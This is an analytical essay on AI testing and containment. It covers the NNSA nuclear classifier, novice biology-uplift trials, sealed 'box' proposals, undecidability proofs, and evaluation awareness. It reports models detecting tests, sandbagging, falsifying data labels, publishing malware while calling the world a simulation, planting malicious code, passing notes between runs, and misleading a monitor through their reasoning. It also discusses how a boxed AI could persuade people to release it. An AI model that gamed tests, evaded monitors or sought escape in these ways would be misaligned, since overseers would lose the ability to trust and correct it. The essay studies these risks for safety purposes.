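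The two explanations are compatible. In Irregular's tests, somebody's mistake let the agents out of the test environment, but a weaker model could have done much less with an open connection. Irregular notes that most leading models could now easily break into the real website. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Irregular expects that better use of existing safeguards may not be enough for stronger models.

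OpenAI's new network limits are meant to hold even if an agent takes over one part of the system. This works only if the two layers don't share a weakness. HiMAT had two sets of controls for lowering its landing gear, and one software fault disabled both. HiMAT's engineers only had to worry about such a fault occurring by chance, but OpenAI's agents spent days looking for one.

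## Testing an AI's nuclear and biological knowledge in restricted settings

The hacking tests of 2026 went wrong when agents acted on computers outside the test. Answering questions about nuclear weapons or viruses harms nobody during a test, because someone would still have to read and act on the answers. But the answers may be hazardous, so testers have to control who sees them. Even if the answers stay secret, releasing the model makes its knowledge available to every user unless something stops the model from sharing it.

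### A filter built from secret tests

Judging an answer about nuclear weapons requires already knowing the right answer, and much of that knowledge is classified, so Anthropic's staff cannot tell whether Claude has given a useful hint or made a plausible mistake. A government expert with clearance can judge the answer but could not fully explain the verdict to the company without revealing classified information.

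Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous information out of Claude. They then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an innocent one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list's level of secrecy low enough for Anthropic to see it, so the company could use the testers' findings without learning the secrets behind them.

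Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to 21 August 2025.

NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' conversations, so they tested the filter on invented prompts, which Anthropic generated from NNSA's examples. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that they used more than 300. NNSA checked how the filter classified the prompts, Anthropic adjusted the filter, and they repeated the process.

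The filter caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were weapons queries and only about 80 in 300 were harmless. A filter with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent could process 80 harmless prompts without wrongly flagging any. In real use, nearly all conversations are harmless. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were dangerous and the filter wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would raise about ten false alarms for each dangerous conversation.

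The filter did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. It flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East, and a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers. This was a fair blind test because they did not know the filter was running, but they used deliberately alarming prompts, and someone seeking help with a real weapon would have reason to be subtler.

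Outsiders can check very little of this. When Anthropic announced the filter, it published neither the list of signs nor any measure of how much Claude could have helped a weapons programme. The second omission matters more, because missing 5 percent of dangerous queries is a minor problem if the model can provide only what is in textbooks, and a serious one if it can provide more. NNSA's involvement makes the figures more credible than if they came from Anthropic alone, but NNSA helped to build the filter, so it was not an independent judge.

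### Other government tests

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024), one of NNSA's three laboratories, announced in July 2024 that it would work with OpenAI to evaluate biological risks. In August 2025 NNSA (2025) reported that a supercomputer at Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network. According to OpenAI, researchers from all three laboratories share the system. A company can therefore supply its model for use in a classified setting without receiving any secrets itself. But the laboratories use these models for research, not to test what the models could do for a weapons builder.

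A US executive order of June 2026 set up classified testing of AI models' hacking skills. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centres to be the assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Such centres could check nuclear tests too. They would still depend on government contracts, so they would probably be better at catching technical errors than at challenging the agencies that pay them.

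The rules for testing can be secret as well as the results. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Chemistry now has a more public test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which the AI company Scale made with the US government's AI testing centre to help agencies judge chemical risks. Makers of such tests, like researchers who study biological risks, can publish only material that is safe for anyone to read.

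### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology

Researchers cannot ask novices to make a dangerous virus, so they test whether AI would help by using harmless stand-in tasks that require some of the same knowledge or skill.

The simplest stand-in is a written test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. By early 2025, according to an essay from METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. AI also helps novices with biology tasks on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

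In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that advantage carried over to a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no instruction in laboratory techniques. The AI group used the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off.

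The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main measure, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results.

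| Participants completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

Only nine people finished, so the main comparison is weak evidence. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI raising it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

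Some results suggested that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

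### Why the novices failed

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that much laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) compares the AI group's conversations with its laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, and finds that many people also failed because they requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded, which made it look as though most had failed in carrying out the procedure.

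This puts the success rate for the hands-on part at up to 41 percent, rather than 21. The effect of better advice would probably be smaller, since people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. But the models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect, though nobody can tell from old conversations how much larger.

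Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience to stop misuse. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But most participants could not complete the whole sequence, even with eight weeks in a laboratory.

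### From the stand-in to the real danger

The changes that made the trial safe and practical also made it less realistic. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified the DNA assembly. This made the trial easier than a real attempt, in which someone would have to obtain everything and make all the steps work together. But participants also could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they used models that are now more than a year old, which made their work harder. These differences may not cancel out, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

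A test with a more dangerous organism would require less extrapolation, but it would also give novices practice in the skills that worry researchers. Although the tasks were harmless, the team asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to consider the risks of publishing the results.

Engineers had formulas for converting the F-15 model's spin to that of the full-size aircraft, although the formulas left out some properties of the airflow. There is no such formula for converting a success rate on harmless laboratory work into the probability of an epidemic, so experts have to use their judgement. The forecasters in this case were wrong even about the trial, where they expected AI to more than double the completion rate. That is a reason to distrust confident estimates of the real danger, whether high or low.

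### When the weights get out

Secure testing and filters work only while the developer controls the model. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic's nuclear filter is a separate system that scans conversations on the company's service. Someone with a copy of Claude's weights could run the model without the filter and retrain it to refuse fewer requests.

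Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the safety tests for one such model, Beam, which was released in November. On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61 percent, the highest of 13 open models. The median human expert scored below 31 percent on questions from their own field.

Reflection nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", because it judges a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. All 13 models beat the expert score, and the top five were within one percentage point of each other. This reasoning is sound for a single release, since withholding Beam would not remove the other models from anyone's computer. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of developers could each add a small risk and call it limited while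 the total risk grew large.

Reflection also argues that open weights let outside researchers inspect a model and find its weaknesses. This is an advantage over the NNSA tests, which outsiders must largely take on trust. However, a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests, but that figure applies to the model as released, before anyone retrains it. Removing dangerous material from the training data would be harder for a user to undo. Reflection filtered out some unwanted material, such as personal data, but has left filtering for particular harms to future models.

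Theft would remove the same protections without the developer having judged the model safe to publish. Beam has about 501 billion parameters, so at one byte each a stolen copy would fit on a portable drive. A thief might keep the copy private, so fewer people would have it than if it were published, but the developer might not know who had it or even that it had been stolen. The Navy could insist that the X-43A sink in one piece so that nothing hazardous washed ashore, but a developer has no similar way to dispose of stolen weights. A company that relies on filters therefore needs to know how much help its model could give without them, and to guard the weights accordingly.

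## The proposal to seal a highly capable AI inside a closed system

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher Chalmers considered much stricter isolation than any the testers of 2026 used. He was asking what would happen if AI systems began designing better ones, and whether people could keep control. The process might end in a superintelligence, which he described as at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

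Under the proposal, developers would build the AI inside a computer simulation, where it could do as it liked but could not act directly on the real world. They would write the simulation's laws so that no action inside it could open a way out. They would then watch the AI in many simulated settings and connect it to the real world only if it seemed benign. Chalmers called this ideal the "leakproof singularity".

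Chalmers had been more hopeful in a talk the year before. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's account of the talk, he presented simulated worlds as both the safest and the most plausible route to superintelligence. In the paper, he concluded that a truly leakproof system was "impossible, or at least pointless".

### Every answer is a way out

An AI that nobody can observe is useless, but observing it lets information out of the closed system, and people may act on that information. People also decide whether to release the AI. Many of the benefits they hope for, such as cures for diseases, might depend on giving it more access to the world, so it could offer those benefits in exchange for access. Chalmers thought a superintelligence could work out what would persuade people to release it. It might not even need to talk to them, since it could behave in ways that would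 lead them to let it out.

A capable AI could choose its answers to influence the people who read them. NASA's research aircraft also sent information to people, but nothing on board selected that information for its effect on the engineers.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a simpler proposal, an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. They found that even this was hard to control. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

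There is little direct evidence about how persuasive a boxed AI would be. Chalmers cites role-playing experiments by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one person played the AI and tried to convince another to let it out. They tested how well one person could persuade another, so they are weak evidence about a machine.

Chalmers concluded that developers would also have to stop information from leaking in. They could not talk to the AI or let it read human texts, and they would have to remove any hints that somebody had designed its world. Today's language models fail this condition because developers train them on huge amounts of human writing. A model trained without such writing would know less about people but would be much less useful.

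*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) defends a less demanding version of this idea. It argues for restricting what an AI can control and dividing up what it knows, and says these limits would help even if an AI could talk its way past some of the people and institutions in its path. But it accepts that the case is weaker for purely digital work, where an AI can learn by trial and error quickly and in parallel. This is a large exception because digital work includes hacking.

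### The case for a limited box

Chalmers still recommended virtual worlds for early systems, around or somewhat above human level. Even an imperfect box would almost certainly be safer than giving such a system a body. Developers could slow the simulation down while they studied the AI, and leave the AI in isolation if they disliked what they found. Chalmers was reluctant to have them switch the simulation off, because that would be a form of genocide if the systems inside were conscious.

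Developers can also limit the system's output. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, credit the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the idea of allowing only yes-or-no answers. Each answer carries one bit of information, so ten answers can convey one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible messages. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes 24,000 bits, so ten bits leave very little room for a persuasive argument or a working computer program.

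But a single bit can do harm if people rely on it. If a hospital asks whether a new drug is safe and acts on a false "yes", patients may die. Narrow outputs therefore give better protection against manipulation than against wrong answers. They also make wrong answers harder to detect, because the AI cannot explain its reasoning.

Developers could also keep runs short by resetting the AI after every question, so that it cannot gradually learn how a particular reader responds. This works only if one run cannot leave information for the next, and OpenAI's agents have exchanged notes between separate runs through a service meant for installing software.

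Developers could also test weaker systems first, much as test pilots gradually expand an aircraft's flight envelope. That is sensible, but it works only if each test gives some warning of problems in the next. DAST-1 completed four test points on its last flight, and its wing broke up on the way to the fifth.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought whose supporters believe that if people switch on a superintelligence before they know how to give it acceptable goals, they can never regain control. If that is right, all useful sealed tests must take place below some level of capability, and developers would need to recognise that level before their systems reach it.

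### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that even if experts could test a superintelligence in a perfectly sealed system without any risk, no general method could verify that it was harmless before they let it out. They reasoned that such a method would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case. Suppose such a program existed, called Halt. A programmer could use it to build another program, Contrary, which reads a program's code and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop when given its own code as input. Contrary then runs forever if Halt outputs "stops", and stops if Halt outputs "runs forever". If Contrary is given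 its own code, Halt's output about it is wrong either way, so Halt cannot exist.

Next, suppose somebody had written a perfect harm-checker, called Harm. It reads any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people. Take any program T and any input I, and build a new program called HaltHarm with two instructions:

1. Run T on I.
2. Do something that harms people.

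The first instruction is harmless, because T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if it reaches the second instruction, which happens only if T stops.

| What T does on input I | What HaltHarm would do | What Harm must report |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Reaches the second instruction | Harmful |
| Runs forever | Never reaches the second instruction | Harmless |

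Given HaltHarm's code, Harm would determine whether T stops on input I, without anyone having to run HaltHarm. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

To apply this result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can run, and that it had at least one way of harming people. They also defined containment unusually, as an ideal control system that stops the AI from acting when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A sealed room that stops everything does not meet this definition, because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem is therefore about distinguishing harmful from harmless behaviour, a narrower subject than the paper's title suggests.

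### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

Soon after the paper appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER points out that the theorem is about a method that works for every program, while engineers need to know about one particular program. Mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, and engineers have similarly proved that an operating system works as intended. CSER added that developers could design an advanced AI not to run arbitrary programs.

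The first point is correct and greatly limits what the theorem implies. The second has become less useful, because developers now sell AI agents largely for their ability to write and run new programs. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, built a version of the proof around such an agent. Their agent has a computer run one program and, if that program finishes, run a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe therefore requires predicting whether the first program will finish.

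A real agent is a particular system, so this doesn't rule out proving it safe. But proving anything about it would be very difficult, because a large model has hundreds of billions of weights that an engineer can't read like ordinary code. CSER itself warned that complex AI systems could be unpredictable in practice even if no theorem proves that they must be.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes a broader claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, who cited Rice's theorem as showing that no general method can decide whether a machine has any non-trivial property, including intelligence. Fox argues that the theorem does not cover every trait of a machine, so deciding whether an arbitrary machine is contained is not necessarily impossible. Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, whereas containment can also depend on what the machine is connected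 to. The HaltHarm argument doesn't use Rice's theorem, so it still applies to programs with a specified harmful action despite Fox's objection.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out Yampolskiy's argument that permanently controlling a superintelligence would be like building a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, then keep it bug-free for a century or more while it modified itself. Haider also argues that complete control, defined as full predictability and total obedience to safety requirements, is unattainable. These arguments are persuasive against promises of permanent control, but a week-long test needs containment to hold for only a week, which is a much weaker requirement.

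### Cautious checkers, time limits and physical barriers

Alfonseca and colleagues accepted in 2021 that a checker could work if people tolerated some mistakes. They wrote that, in the best case, its error rate could be as small as anyone liked but never zero. An earlier version of the paper (Alfonseca and colleagues, 2016) did not include this concession.

A checker can also reject every program it cannot prove safe, so that its only mistakes are rejecting safe programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives eBPF as a working example. It lets users add small programs to the core of an operating system only if a verifier can prove them safe.

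Such a checker also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody has proved the conjecture, so a cautious checker has to reject the program. Rejections can also become more common as programs grow. In one set of very simple simulated machines, a crude but safe rule accepted 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three internal states and only 47.3 percent of those with five.

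A time limit is another way to avoid the halting problem. If testers will stop a program after a million steps, a checker can run it in a sandbox for that long and see whether it does anything forbidden. This always gives the right answer for that period if the sandbox holds, though OpenAI's failed in 2026.

Pérez-Acle proved that no checker can always be right and also be much faster than running the program. The proof uses another program that gets the checker's verdict on itself and then does the opposite, so any verdict that arrives before time runs out is wrong. In a simulation, eight checkers were each tested on a program written to defeat them. The checker that ran each program for the full time was always right, while the other seven were wrong at every time limit.

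Ordinary programs were much easier to check. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 percent were unsafe. A test of eight steps missed 30 percent of the unsafe programs in the longest group, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none. A low error rate on ordinary programs is therefore weak evidence about programs designed to get past the checker, which a capable AI might write itself.

Franco and Gershenson reached a similar conclusion about agents. If developers limit how long an agent runs and how much information it can handle, a checker can in principle decide whether the agent is safe. But the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all such problems.

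A physical barrier works without anyone having to judge what is inside it, so these theorems do not apply to it. The Navy had no proof that the X-43A's booster would fly safely, but it didn't need proof to protect the public, because the sea below was empty. A computer in a locked room with no network connection provides similar protection, as long as nothing leaves the room.

### When somebody has to use the output

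Letting people use the AI's answers creates a deliberate opening in the barrier. The barrier still stops the AI from acting directly, which is valuable, but somebody has to decide which answers are safe to let through, which again requires recognising harm. This is harder than in Pérez-Acle's proofs, where the forbidden action is one specified operation that a computer can detect, because the harm from an answer depends on who reads it and what they do next.

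The time limit also loses much of its value, because people can keep using the AI's output after the AI stops running. If the AI writes a program, somebody may run it for years. Engineers can set a new limit for the program and check it again, but they cannot do this for advice or a scientific idea.

Even the simpler question of whether the output reveals a secret can be impossible to answer. One test is to run the program twice with different secrets and compare the outputs. Outputs that match so far may differ later, and a run with shorter output may have stopped or may only be slower. Pérez-Acle proved that when programs can run forever, no method can confirm every program that leaks or every program that does not. A time limit again makes the question answerable, but the comparison then wrongly rejects some programs whose two runs print the same endless output at different speeds.

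Cautious checking is the strongest option, provided the AI can supply a proof with its answer. Pérez-Acle cites proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that a simple checker can verify. The user then doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the program, so the method could work for a boxed AI, including for mathematics. But it covers only properties that people can state precisely. A proof might show that a program never deletes a file, but nobody knows how to write a similar proof that a biology protocol could not help someone make a weapon.

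Checking each answer separately can also miss harm, because harmless pieces can combine into something harmful. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which a combination of models produced insecure code in 43 percent of trials, compared with 3 percent for models working alone. A checker would need to track everything that had already left the closed system and what people outside could combine it with.

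*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes taking people out of the process by keeping several different superintelligences in separate boxes and having them check one another. The paper does not explain how to build the boxes, and it acknowledges that adding boxes raises the risk that at least one AI will escape. If each box had a 1 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, ten boxes would have nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one failure. The protocol might help people decide which AI to trust, but it assumes that containment has already been solved.

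Sealing an AI for a test is easier than sealing one for everyday use, because testers may need only a score. An automatic grader inside the box could mark each task as passed or failed and then delete the answers. The results for the 898 tasks in ExploitGym would fit in 898 bits, about the length of one sentence. Nobody would have to read the AI's answers or act on them, so the AI would have little opportunity to persuade anyone, and there would be no dangerous instructions to leak.

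This protection would greatly limit what testers could learn. Investigators read records of the work of OpenAI's agents to learn how the agents had cooperated. A list of passes and failures would not have shown their cooperation. A score would also mislead testers if the AI behaved differently in tests than in real use. And if the developer releases the model because of a good score, people will use its answers without the protection of the closed system.

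## AI systems that can tell a test from real use

An AI model may notice that it is being tested and act differently, in which case its behaviour in isolation is a poor guide to its behaviour outside. Engineers testing the F-15 model did not face this problem. They had to allow for its size and mismatched Reynolds number, but the aircraft could not detect a test and change how it flew.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, define evaluation awareness as a model's capability to distinguish tests from deployment (real use). They treat it separately from a model's tendency to consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested and to act on its conclusion. Acting on that conclusion can distort test results. A model might behave well because it infers that it is being watched, or badly because it infers that nothing in the test is real. It might also hide a dangerous skill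 by deliberately performing poorly, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Asking, reading and looking inside

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues did this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, in what Li and colleagues call the first systematic measurement. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

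Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI beat that company's older ones. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, would still rate the real one as more likely to be a test about one time in nine.

These scores depend partly on how researchers run the test. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Models from all three companies also tended to rate Claude's transcripts as more like real use, so they were probably responding partly to writing style. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task.

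Researchers can read the reasoning a model writes as it works, without prompting it. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, searched the reasoning of a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for statements that it was in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Apollo's results along with OpenAI's own figures for coding tasks.

| Setting | Model | Samples with voiced awareness |
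|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Apollo's tests, next level down ("xhigh") | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, "xhigh" | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |

The rise from 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 to 41.1 percent for Astra covers more than one generation of models. GPT-5.6 Sol came between them, but Apollo could not read its reasoning. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than Anthropic's earlier models.

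A model can also pick up signs of a test without mentioning them in its output. Researchers look for this in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the activations of six models separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 in every model. This shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes tests from real use, but not that the models use it.

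Anthropic searched for such signals in Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that about 29 percent of transcripts had signals suggesting the model privately considered it might be in a test. A clear internal signal appeared in 6.8 percent of individual turns, but only 0.3 percent of turns had both a signal and a written mention of a possible test. If Anthropic's method is right, anyone reading only the text would have missed about 96 percent of the turns with a signal.

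Researchers can then strengthen or suppress these signals and see whether the model behaves differently. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which this changed safety-related behaviour. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than counting remarks because the task stays the same, but changing the signal may also disturb something else in the model.

### When suspicion changes behaviour

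*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 recognised alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 14 percent of samples. Across all the tests, more awareness went with less covert misbehaviour, but there was no consistent link within individual test environments. The overall correlation arose because GPT-5 deceived less in the environments where it also voiced more suspicion, so Apollo stopped treating it as clear evidence that awareness of being tested made GPT-5 behave better.

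Other results are also mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1 percent, and another in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports experiments on 37 open models in which detecting a test and changing behaviour could diverge substantially. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* cites tests for scheming in which models took more covert actions after researchers removed their reasoning about being tested. The effect seems to depend on the model and the test, so developers can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

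OpenAI now counts "metagaming" and "oversight gaming" separately. Metagaming is any reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the model. Oversight gaming is the narrower case in which the model appears to act on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Another AI model judges this by reading the written reasoning, and OpenAI acknowledges that this method cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

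In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often voiced awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

Voiced suspicion alone could not have lowered Astra's measured rate by much. If Astra voiced suspicion in 41.1 percent of these runs and never falsified labels when it did, its falsification rate in the remaining runs would be 0.17 ÷ 0.589, or about 0.29 percent, still far below Sol's. The effect could be far larger if Astra also recognised tests without saying so. If it had recognised 99 percent of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of them, its rate in the rest would be 17 percent. There is no evidence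 that this happened, but Apollo's caution is reasonable because OpenAI also found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model can also treat the real world as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 did so, at least in its written reasoning, when it published malicious software during one of Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests. Anthropic later investigated whether the model could have known that it was acting in the real world.

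Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action in that run, without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79 percent of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence after only about 1 percent of its actions. When real security companies' scanners installed its software, it treated the scanners as scripted actors.

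The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the software, as many as 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the 250th of about 1,880 actions, this had dropped to around 15 percent. The model admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, and 13 percent of the time otherwise. Asking a model what it believes is therefore unreliable, because the answer can depend on what it has already done and who it thinks will read its reply.

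Editing the transcript showed that changing Mythos 5's stated belief did not necessarily change its behaviour. Adding evidence that the target was real, just before the model committed to its plan, raised the share of replays in which it mentioned that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. It still went ahead in about 45 percent of replays, the same as before. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier.

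Training may have contributed. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that the setting was simulated. In one case, it used a colleague's payment card to buy a ticket because, as it correctly believed, it was in "a sandbox anyway". But this behaviour became less common as training went on, and Anthropic found no definitive cause, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

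The mistaken belief also affected the monitoring. When one of Anthropic's automated monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at risk. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. OpenAI and others rely on written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but in this case it made the monitor worse at doing so.

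Repeating such an incident safely means simulating it, so the model's excuse that the situation is fake becomes true. In Anthropic's simulated version, whenever a model took a seriously harmful action, it had already said that the whole environment or the people in it were fake. AISI had the same difficulty with Astra. It simulated a hard hacking test in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra tried to plant malicious code and invented people to help. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly.

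AISI noted that if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, these runs are much weaker evidence about the real world. However, the Mythos 5 incident shows that a model can also justify its actions by wrongly concluding that it is in a simulation. The safest model would act as though a suspected simulation might be real. Its test results would also be easier to trust, because suspecting a simulation would barely change its behaviour.

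### Realism against isolation

Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic called this an "urgent sign that our evaluation scenarios need to be made more realistic". One way is to start from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, cut each conversation off before the last turn, and had Astra and Sol complete that turn. Another AI model simulated their tools' responses, so a reckless command could not damage a live system.

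Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of real and simulated transcripts and asked it to pick the real one. Sol picked Astra's simulated transcript 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But Astra was the model being tested, and it may have noticed differences that Sol missed. Astra voiced awareness of being tested more than 12 times as often as the models that did the original work. OpenAI gives this comparison less weight because the original work came from a mixture of models.

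Awareness of being tested does not seem to explain Astra's advantage over Sol, at least where the models voiced it. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced this awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. But the replays cover only what staff had asked models to do before, so they are good evidence about ordinary coding work and weaker evidence about how a model would act if it had a rare opportunity to do great damage.

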